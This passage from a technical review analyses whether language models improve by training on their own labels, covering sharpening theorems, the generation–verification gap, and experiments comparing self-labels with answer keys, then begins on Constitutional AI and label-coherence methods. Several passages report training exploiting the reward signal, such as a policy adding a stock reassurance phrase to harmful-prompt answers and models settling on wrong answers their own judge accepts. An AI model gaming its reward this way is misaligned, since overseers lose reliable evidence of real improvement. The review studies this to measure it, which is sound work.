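Sharpening can raise average accuracy even if the top answer is usually wrong. Suppose the top answer is correct on a share $q$ of such questions, and one of the other eight answers is correct on the rest. Before training, average accuracy is $0.2q+0.1(1-q)$. After complete sharpening it is $q$, which is higher whenever $q$ exceeds one ninth. With $q=30\%$, accuracy rises from 13% to 30%, although the model gives a wrong answer with probability 1 on the other 70% of questions.

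### Guarantees for filtering and for reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues count the total number $m$ of answers that a method has to sample. Let $\Pi$ be the family of models that training can produce. For the hardest families, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs at least about

$$m\gtrsim\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,[1+\log(C/\varepsilon)]}$$

samples to give the top answer more than half the probability on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Filtering, the method in the example, succeeds with probability at least $1-\rho$ using

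$$m=O\!\left(\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. Apart from $\delta$ and the logarithms, the two expressions match, so in the worst case no method of this type does much better than filtering. Halving the share of failed prompts takes about four times as many samples. An adaptive version, which draws more samples for some prompts than for others, needs only about twice as many.

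Coverage is hard to satisfy for long answers. If each token of the top answer has a 95% probability, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6% at 100 tokens and less than one in 100 billion at 500 tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results that accept answers nearly as probable as the top one, which weakens the requirement considerably.

Their reinforcement-learning method trains on pairs of sampled answers. It resembles DPO, but its labels are numbers, because training fits the difference in implicit reward to the difference in log-probability. The ideal result is

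$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the top answer in the example rises from 20% to 99.6%. But if another answer had a probability of 19% and the rest were rare, the top answer would reach only about 64%. The guarantee therefore requires the top answer to be at least $1+\gamma$ times as probable as any other, and the number of samples grows as $1/\gamma^2$. Filtering does not need this margin, since it picks the more probable answer however small the difference.

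Adding an exploration bonus can remove the dependence on coverage if the model family has a simple enough structure. For some families whose logits are linear functions of known features, the bonus exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. Exploration does not change the target, so it helps the model reach its own top answer sooner even when that answer is wrong.

### Whether the top answer tends to be right

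Whether probable answers are good answers has to be tested separately from the theorems. Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable answer gave higher accuracy than choosing one at random for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, but did so on at least one task for each model.

In some combinations, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak starting model whose probabilities carried little information about correctness. Another, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, was a bias towards short answers. A 20-token answer whose tokens average 80% probability has a total probability of 1.2%, twice that of a 100-token answer whose tokens average 95%, so the rule favours the short answer even if the longer one works through the problem properly.

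Training on the selected samples preserved some of the gains. Compared with the starting model's greedy answers, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B's rose by about 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because the researchers chose combinations that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

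### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure directly how much a model's judgements could improve its answers. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average accuracy of policy $\pi$, and let $s(x,y)$ be the judge's score for an answer. Reweighting the policy's answers by a function $w$ of this score gives

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,w(s(x,y)),\qquad \text{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi).$$

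In the simplest case, $w$ is 1 for answers that the judge approves and 0 for the rest. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and as judge it approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approved correct answers are then 48% of the total and approved wrong answers are 16%, so 75% of the approved answers are correct and the gap is 75 − 60 = 15 points. If the trained model's accuracy falls short of the approved answers' accuracy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon_{\text{update}}$.

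A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one percentage point. The researchers therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, then averages over questions. With the figures above, the relative gap for a single question would be 15/40, or 37.5%.

They sampled 128 answers per question from models without instruction tuning, and each model judged each of its own answers once. For GSM8K, the judge gave a short explanation and then a score out of ten. For Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the score was the probability of the word "Correct". The Sudoku puzzles were 4×4. The table gives results for the Qwen2 family.

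| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 26.2% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K gap (points) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K relative gap | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 14.3% |
| Natural Questions accuracy | 6.5% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions gap (points) | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku accuracy | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku gap (points) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

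On GSM8K, the relative gap grew steadily with model size, but the absolute gap did not. Song and colleagues suggest that, with a suitable judging method, the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training compute. In the older Qwen1.5 family, however, the relative gap fell from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion before rising again. Some families of instruction-tuned models showed no consistent trend, which limits what the finding implies for self-labelled loops, since many of them start from instruction-tuned models.

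The judging prompt mattered as much as model size. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, filtering by the probability of "Correct" lowered GSM8K accuracy by as much as 5.6 points, while filtering by a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation raised it by 1.8. The smallest Qwen2 model gained 3.4 to 4.6 points when Song and colleagues kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" for each question, although they conclude that small models cannot improve themselves. The largest Qwen2 model gained 3.7 points when an answer had to pass three different judging prompts, compared with at most 2.5 points for any one of them. Each prompt seems to bring out somewhat different information. But the researchers used an answer key to find the best thresholds, and a closed loop would not have one.

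On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model. Checking an answer about who won an election requires the same fact as giving one, so a model that lacks the fact has little basis for judging the answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) is devoted to the gap on factual questions.

The Sudoku results are more surprising. Checking a completed grid takes far less computation than solving the puzzle, but only three of the largest models had a clear positive gap. A task that is easy to check in principle helps a model only if the model can carry out the check. Filtering would raise accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 but lower it slightly for Llama-3-70B.

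### Why the gap closes

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each on the answers it had approved. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On MATH, this took about four rounds. When the judge used the probability of "Correct", the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model nearly disappeared after one round.

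In the first round on GSM8K, the accuracy of the two smaller models rose by more than the gap. Part of the improvement came from learning to write final answers in the format the benchmark required, rather than from better reasoning or the judge's choices.

A simple calculation shows why a judge that is right more often than chance can soon stop being useful. In the earlier example, the model's judge approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table gives the model's accuracy if each round of training exactly reproduces the approved answers.

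| Round | Judge makes new, independent errors each time | Judge repeats its verdict on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% |

If the judge's errors are independent from round to round, each round doubles the odds that an answer is correct, so accuracy would approach 100%. If the judge instead repeats its verdicts, it has already approved every answer left after the first round. Filtering again then removes nothing, and the gap is zero even though a quarter of the answers are wrong.

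The measured gaps look more like the repeated-verdict case, though the real judge also changed between rounds. Further evidence comes from the variety of the models' answers, as the chance of finding a correct answer among many samples fell during training. It also fell when a stronger but imperfect model judged the answers, but not when they were checked against an answer key. Song and colleagues infer that training concentrates probability on wrong answers that the judge accepts.

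### Guarantees for repeated rounds

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar mathematics. Fu and colleagues analyse the loop described earlier, in which the current policy's log-probability is the reward, so the judge changes in every round. The loop samples $n$ pairs per round and uses the same numerical labels as Huang and colleagues' method. Its main measure is

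$$\kappa_t=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's top answer in round $t$. At the start, $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient. A high value means that the model spreads its probability widely.

Their result for one update is a lower bound on failure, which they define as giving at most half the probability to the new model's own top answer. In the hardest cases, whatever the algorithm, the share of prompts that fail is at least about

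$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in $n$ and $\kappa_0$. A starting model with a $\kappa_0$ one hundred times as large needs one hundred times as many samples for the same bound. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, a single update can fail on a constant share of prompts.

For $T$ rounds, with $\beta$ at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, they prove that the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

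$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=\frac{1}{\sqrt c},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the top answer and the next. The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated training overcomes a poor starting model, and they connect this with experiments in which most of the improvement came early.

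The definition of $c$ weakens this conclusion. The minimum that defines $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The shrinking term $B_T$ is therefore never larger than the constant term $A$, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. In the example of the 20% answer, $\kappa_0=5$ and $c$ is at most 0.2. With $c=0.2$ and $n=10{,}000$, $A+B_T$ is 4.47 after one round, 2.57 after two and 2.28 after three, and it can't fall below 2.24. An uncertain starting model still affects the bound through $c$, however long training lasts. Quadrupling the samples per round would lower the bound by about as much as an unlimited number of extra rounds.

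This describes the proven bound, and a real model could improve faster. But the theorem does not show that repetition removes the disadvantage of a poor start.

### Certainty about the same answer

The result for repeated rounds is compatible with the limit on sharpening because the two concern different quantities. Sharpening determines which answer the model moves towards, while the new bounds describe how reliably a limited number of samples makes the model certain of an answer. In the idealised loop, the model moves towards the same answer in every round. With $\beta=1$, each exact update squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one.

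| Round | Top answer | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 33% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.4% |

No update changes the order of the answers. If the top answer was wrong at the start, the loop makes the model confident in that wrong answer, which still meets the theorem's criterion for success. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are not meant to fit an external preference.

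Their measure, $\kappa$, can't safeguard against collapse, in which a flawed model amplifies its own biases, though they also describe the result as such a safeguard. A model that answers "0" to every question with complete certainty has a $\kappa$ of 1, the best possible value. The collapsed models in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs, which gave nearly the same final answer to every question, could also score well if $\kappa$ considered only final answers.

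The theorem's definition of failure can be just as misleading. A model that writes long answers rarely gives half its probability to one exact wording, so it would count as failing on nearly every prompt even if its answers had improved. Yuan and colleagues' loop raised win rates on everyday requests, which did not require the model to settle on a single wording. The theory applies most naturally to short answers, or to longer ones grouped by their final result.

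### Where working loops break the assumptions

| Result | What it assumes | How working loops differ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, Huang and colleagues | A fixed judge; training that reproduces the selected answers | The judge changes between rounds, and training is short and approximate |
| Training on pairs, Huang and colleagues | A fixed judge, a clear margin and exact optimization | Many pairs are close calls, and the usual labels record only which answer won |
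| Exploration, Huang and colleagues | The same, and a family of models with a simple structure | No proof shows that large Transformers have this structure |
| Gain from the gap, Song and colleagues | A trained model that matches the accuracy of the reweighted answers | Training also changes format and length, and repeated errors close the gap |
| One-update lower bound, Fu and colleagues | The hardest family of models and independently sampled answers | A real family may be easier, so failure need not be as common |
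| Repeated rounds, Fu and colleagues | Exact optimization; confidence and margins that stay above fixed minimums | Updates are approximate, and nothing keeps margins from becoming very small |

The bound for repeated rounds does not include errors by the judge. The reward is defined as the model's log-probability, so the only errors come from limited sampling. Independent sampling errors average out, which is why the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. If a judge read and scored the answers instead, a larger $n$ would not remove its systematic errors.

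The theorems allow prompts to share parameters, but they assume that the model family contains the ideal model and that training finds it. Under these assumptions, learning the right probabilities for one prompt never worsens the probabilities for another. In a real network, a limited number of training steps can move all answers in a common direction, as in Ding's model, and change which answer ranks highest. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that extending their guarantees to full Transformers remains an open problem.

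This interference could also help. In the idealised loop, a wrong top answer stays on top forever, so a closed loop can correct it only if an assumption fails, for example through transfer from other prompts or an inexact update. The single-problem runs by He and colleagues included changes in both directions. None of these theorems predicts which direction will be more common.

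## Comparisons with answer keys, stronger teachers and untrained controls

The theorems don't establish how much accuracy a model loses in practice by labelling its own answers. To measure this, researchers train copies of one model on the same questions, using the model's own labels for some copies and oracle labels, which come from an answer key, for others. They also test an untrained copy to see how much scores change by chance.

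### The cost of self-made labels on logic puzzles

Qi and colleagues made this comparison with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

They trained Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In the strict loop described at the start, the model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. With the usual threshold of 0.6, at least ten of the 16 verdicts had to agree before a solution could enter a DPO pair. The oracle version was the same, except that it judged solutions by comparing the final answer with the answer key.

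In a multi-turn version, the judge also explained what was wrong, and the model revised its solution up to four times. If the judge rejected a draft and accepted the next revision, the two formed a pair. In a curriculum version, the model trained first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
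|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Self-labels, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Self-labels with revisions | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Self-labels, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-labels, curriculum | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| Oracle labels, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Self-labels, then oracle labels | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
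| Oracle labels, curriculum | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues put the gap between self-labels and oracle labels at 8 to 13 points, measured against the 53.3% in the last row. The oracle-label model reached 53.3% after two stages of training, so that score is too high a standard for a single round. The gap widens from 5.9 points after one round each to 8.5 after two curriculum stages, because the second stage added 6.7 points with oracle labels but only 4.1 with self-labels.

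The order of the labels matters too. A self-labelled first stage followed by an oracle second stage also reached 53.3%, so using self-labels in the first stage did not lower accuracy. When the oracle stage came first, the self-labelled second stage changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.4 points, depending on the threshold. A developer who can get only one round of correct labels would do better to use them in the second stage.

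The gain from repeated rounds is less certain than the 44.1% accuracy suggests, because that result came from the best of four thresholds for the third round. The other three gave 40.4% to 42.6%, and a developer without an answer key could not tell which threshold to use. Averaged over the thresholds, accuracy was 42.2% after two rounds and 42.4% after three.

Three rounds of self-labelled training on puzzles with two or three people nearly doubled the model's accuracy on puzzles with six to eight. But using oracle labels in the second round, still with only small puzzles, raised that accuracy to 30.2%, so self-labelling missed much of the possible transfer to larger puzzles.

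### Which models benefit

| Model, one round of training | Before | Self-labels | Self-labels with revisions | Oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The 12B model with revisions achieved 87% of the oracle gain, but its oracle figure comes from only one round. A second oracle round might widen the gap, since the 4B model gained almost seven more points from one. The 1B model improved at only one of four thresholds. Factors other than size also matter, since the Qwen model is larger than Gemma 3 4B but achieved just 16% of the oracle gain.

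Differences in judging help explain why the 4B model improved and the 1B model did not. Given 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the 4B judge approved 26 correct ones and 21 incorrect ones. If its verdicts on the two solutions in a pair are independent, about 60% of its pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution have the right label. The 1B judge approved 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions, which gives 52% by the same calculation. Gao and colleagues found that training still helped when 45% of labels were flipped at random, so a 40% error rate is compatible with a gain of ten points. After one round, the 4B judge approved 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions, which would make about 88% of such labels right.

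Revising has a similar threshold. One round of revision by the 4B model corrected 27 of 41 wrong solutions and introduced errors into 12 of 59 correct ones. For the 1B model, helpful and harmful changes nearly cancelled out.

Gains were smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on self-labelled answers to 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Increasing the training set to 40,000 pairs lowered accuracy on two of the five benchmarks. Many of the questions have no checkable answer, so there is no oracle run for comparison.

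Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge cannot tell plausible open-ended solutions from correct ones. But the judge's accuracy on other questions does not predict the gains well. In separate tests, the 4B judge correctly judged 81–89% of MATH answers but only 53–60% of puzzle solutions, yet the puzzles brought the larger gain. A judge can score well on MATH partly because most of the answers are correct, which also leaves fewer wrong answers to reject.

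### Why an untrained model seems to change

Average accuracy does not show which problems a model has learned to solve and which it can no longer solve. Comparing results problem by problem can show this, but some results change even without training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, with no further training in between and always taking the most probable next token. Six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong.

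Batching was the main cause of the changed verdicts. A server processes many requests together, and the other requests in a batch can alter rounding enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

Sampling many answers can also make a model appear to have learned when it hasn't. A common test counts a problem as newly solvable if the model gave no correct answer in 128 samples before training and at least one in 128 afterwards. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts before training and, even if training changes nothing, a 47% chance of succeeding at least once afterwards. Applied to the untrained model, this test counted 7 of 25 problems from the AIME contests as newly solvable. Requiring two correct answers removed all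 seven, but across 110 comparisons between evaluations done without training, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as learned.

Xu and colleagues pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem. They used Fisher's exact test to check whether the trained model's success rate over 128 attempts at each problem was significantly higher than the pooled rate, and they corrected for testing many problems. If the untrained model never solved a problem, one success after training gives a p-value of 0.08, while three give a p-value of 0.0006. As a check, they ran the test on each untrained evaluation as if it came from a trained model, and it found no improvement on any problem.

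### A stronger teacher and rarely solved problems

They then trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on solutions from different sources, using the same 256 questions per round. The model was trained only to imitate selected solutions, with no rejected ones for contrast, so the experiment gives more direct evidence about self-made labels than about DPO. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The table covers 60 AIME problems, including 22 that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

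| Solutions used for training | Change in accuracy, each run (points) | Rarely solved problems improved, each run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, chosen by majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| The model's own, chosen by answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| The teacher's, chosen by answer key | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The answer key did no better than the majority vote on rarely solved problems, though it had only one run. A key can pick out correct solutions only if the model writes some, which it hardly ever does on problems this hard. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, found the correct solution to 78% of the logic puzzles within 32 attempts, so there were correct solutions for better labels to pick out. Self-labelling may therefore fall short because the labels are wrong or because there are no good answers to label, and an answer key fixes only the first problem.

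In a statistical model of the results, teacher training increased the odds of a correct answer nearly seven times as much on rarely solved problems as on the others, so its larger overall effect does not fully explain its advantage on these problems. The effect of majority-vote training did not clearly differ between the two groups.

The result is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Over all runs, training on the teacher's solutions improved performance on five of them, and training on the model's own solutions improved it on two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The evidence therefore applies only to problems that the untrained model rarely solves.

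### Losses behind a rising average

Xu and colleagues measured losses on 1,163 maths problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. They counted a problem as "solved" once its success rate reached 59% and "unsolved" once it fell below 41%. Between those limits it kept its previous status, which filtered out small fluctuations.

After majority-vote training, the model failed 88 problems it had previously solved. After training with an answer key, it failed 106. The median number of such losses for an untrained model was 8. In each training run, more than half of the losses were larger than any change in 20 comparisons between untrained evaluations. Yet average accuracy in the answer-key run rose by 5.6 points. Correct labels did not prevent these losses, so mislabelling cannot be the whole cause. Interference between problems through shared parameters is a plausible alternative,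 but the experiment did not test it.

These counts do not give a general rate of forgetting, because the researchers chose problems on which a change would be easy to detect. The researchers also could not compare losses under the teacher, because its student wrote much longer answers, and after one round 65% of them hit the length limit and counted as wrong.

Training was more dependable with the answer key than with majority voting. On a subset of 175 problems, across three runs that differed only in random seed, the answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points, while majority voting changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

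Using the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning was riskier. On AIME, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, a form of the majority-vote collapse seen in longer runs. In one run, the accuracy of the votes rose from 78% to 85% just before the update that ruined the model. Label quality is therefore not a safe basis for deciding when to stop training.

The experiment used one model, three rounds of training and an adapter with few trainable parameters. Training for longer or training more parameters might give different results.

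### More attempts per problem

Another way to test for new ability is to compare the models at different numbers of attempts. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, did this with small programs that transform text such as names and dates. Given two examples of a transformation, Qwen3-4B wrote a program, which an interpreter checked on further examples. The model then trained on its own programs that passed. No larger model was involved, but the interpreter provided an external signal, so wrong labels cannot explain much of the result.

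Strozzi calls the outcome "amplification" if gains do not accelerate and the trained model stays within what the starting model can solve with many attempts. The outcome is "compounding" if gains accelerate or the trained model exceeds that limit. In all four training runs, the trained model scored higher at pass@8, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but the starting model scored higher at pass@64.

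For example, suppose the starting model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems in 20% of attempts and the other half in 0.5%.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 8 | 34% | 44% |
| 64 | 96% | 64% |

In the four runs, which Strozzi describes as indicative rather than conclusive, training helped users who want one answer but harmed those who can check 64. In Qi and colleagues' three rounds of self-labelling, pass@1 on the puzzles rose by 13 points, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Their training therefore did not reduce the number of puzzles the model could solve in 32 attempts, but it hardly increased it either.

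Strozzi notes one reported exception, ProRL, in which a model trained with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning solved problems that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given. That training relied on verifiable rewards, so the result does not show that a closed loop can do the same.

### Improvement after ordinary training has stalled

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, got further gains from a model that ordinary reinforcement learning no longer improved. A model can find mistakes more easily when it has a correct solution for comparison, so they showed Qwen3-8B reference solutions while it criticised attempts. They then trained a copy to give the same criticism without seeing the solutions. Finally, they froze this critic and trained the model that writes the answers to revise them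 in response to the criticism, rewarding it when the final answer matched the answer key.

The training rewarded revised answers, but first attempts also improved. Their accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard maths problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Using the same computation for more ordinary reinforcement learning produced no gain, so extra training time probably doesn't explain the improvement.

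Most of the improvement did not depend on the reference solutions. Over both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model criticised itself without having seen any reference solutions, and to 31.2% with the specially trained judge. Both versions still used the answer key for the reward, so Wu and Raghunathan show that self-criticism can help a model learn more from correct answers, but not that it can replace them.

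The hardest problems were those that the original model failed in all 32 attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time would still fail all 32 attempts about half the time, so the original model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally.

### Training without any labels

*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-evolving Post-Training (SePT), which comes closer to a closed loop. The model writes one answer per question and trains to imitate it, whether or not it is correct. In the main experiments, the sampling temperature starts below 1, so tokens the model already favours appear more often than usual, and imitating them strengthens the preference. After every two updates, the updated model writes the next batch of answers.

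Lowering the temperature can also improve an untrained model's answers, so the researchers used the untrained model at its best temperature as a control. The scores below are averages of pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained, temperature 1 | Untrained, best temperature | After SePT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6 | 44.1 | 50.7 |
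| Average of seven other models | 33.0 | 37.3 | 37.9 |

For the seven other models, the temperature setting accounts for nearly 90% of the apparent gain, and none clearly beat the control on this score. The gains on the first two models are much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

For these two models, training seems to do more than imitate a lower temperature. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it changed the most likely next token at 7 of 240 tested points in a solution, which no temperature setting could do. Updating the model that writes the training solutions also mattered. A student that learned only from a frozen copy of the starting model reached 40.7% on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for SePT. Another student that started from the original weights but learned from a frozen SePT-trained model reached 64.9%.

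Some of this benefit comes from giving a readable final result more often. At the same temperature, 95% of the SePT-trained model's answers to training questions contained one, compared with 81% for the starting model. The share of correct answers rose from 37% to 49%. If the unreadable answers would have been right as often as the readable ones, readability explains about half of this increase.

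Pass@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 61.0% to 67.9%, which seems to conflict with Strozzi's result. But the untrained control used a temperature of 0.3, chosen for the best average score, and higher temperatures favour pass@32, so it might have scored higher at another temperature. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to show a crossover.

SePT takes its questions from existing datasets, and Li and colleagues used benchmark answers to choose the control's temperature and the checkpoint they reported. Choosing the best checkpoint cannot explain the differences in the tests with frozen writers, because those tests used fixed endpoints. On the main question set, reinforcement learning with an answer key scored higher than SePT for all three models they compared.

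Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tested whether a model's own scores add anything once an answer key has removed the wrong solutions. They made DPO pairs from two correct solutions, ordered by how the model's uncertainty varied over each one. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.25 points higher when trained on these pairs than on random pairs of correct solutions. Using the same score to weight examples for imitation raised its average by 1.93 points over equal weighting, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 3.44. An outside judge did not rate the chosen solutions above randomly chosen correct ones, and for this model rated them slightly lower, so a solution's apparent quality may be a poor guide to its value for training.

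### Earlier results against these controls

The large declines in long training runs are real. R-Zero lost 14 points between its peak and its last round, and Command R7B lost 19 when it judged its own answers. Both losses far exceed the seven-point spread between Xu and colleagues' majority-vote runs. Large gains that recur across models are also unlikely to be noise. For example, TTRL raised MATH-500 scores by 5 to 17 points for all five models that Wang and colleagues tested. The size of such gains could still depend on sampling temperature and answer format.

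Small gains from single runs are much less secure. Garg and colleagues' 3.6-point gain for Mistral is within the range produced by changing the seed in majority-vote training, although the methods differ. The one-point gain from noise handling in Spread Preference Annotation is even less secure. In He and colleagues' experiment, the preferred answer changed on 3 of 25 problems after training on each one. Without an untrained comparison, three changes are too few to show whether self-training tends to correct mistakes or create them.

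Prasad and colleagues found that majority votes work almost as well as an answer key. The 12B model's result on logic puzzles fits that finding, but the smaller models' results do not. The finding probably holds when a model already gets the right answer often and its wrong answers vary. None of the closed loops has convincingly taught a model to solve problems it could not solve before, once researchers account for lucky samples and give the starting model enough attempts.

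For everyday requests, Yin and colleagues' random-label control still supports the claim that a model's own labels carry useful information, because training on random labels sharply lowered the win rate while training on the model's own labels raised it. But these requests have no answer key, so no one has measured how much worse self-labelling does on them than training on correct labels.

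## Evidence on safety and values rather than accuracy

Harmlessness, honesty and adherence to a written principle have no answer key either, so studies of them rely on human judgements or, more often, on scores from another language model. Most of these studies examine only one part of the loop, such as who writes the answers or who labels them.

### Written principles instead of harm labels

In an early attempt to do without human labels for harm, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. It then criticises its answer under one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and rewrites it. The model makes four revisions per prompt, and a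 pre-trained model then learns to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, the resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. A language model compares them using a randomly chosen principle and gives the probability that each is better. These probabilities become the labels for a separate preference model, whose scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The method is a forerunner of the self-labelled loop rather than an example of it, because the judge was usually a pre-trained model, not the policy, and did not change during training.

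The judge supplied all 182,831 harmlessness labels, but people wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts, and 42,496 of the harmful requests. People also supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, and the starting model had itself learned from human feedback.

Crowdworkers found the final models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human harm labels. Part of this advantage may come from a change in the workers' instructions. When the human harm labels were collected, the instructions led workers to reward evasive answers, but the workers who compared the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

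Graded probabilities worked much better as labels than all-or-nothing choices. When the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40% and 60%. For a confident verdict, this is label smoothing with $\varepsilon=0.4$, which limits the preference model's optimal margin to about 0.41. Without the clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

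With too much training, the policy could also become overly harsh or add "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Researchers noticed these problems by reading the answers. If nobody had read them, training could have kept rewarding the phrase. Rewriting the principles seemed to help.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used only a brief description of the task, such as deciding which answer is more helpful and harmless. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

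$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well a pre-trained model predicts each label from all the others, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as ranking A above B and also B above A. Suppose one label ranks honesty as more harmless than lying, and another ranks writing correct code as more harmless than hacking the tests. Each makes the other easier to predict, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness.

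Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise $U$ and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape early mistakes.

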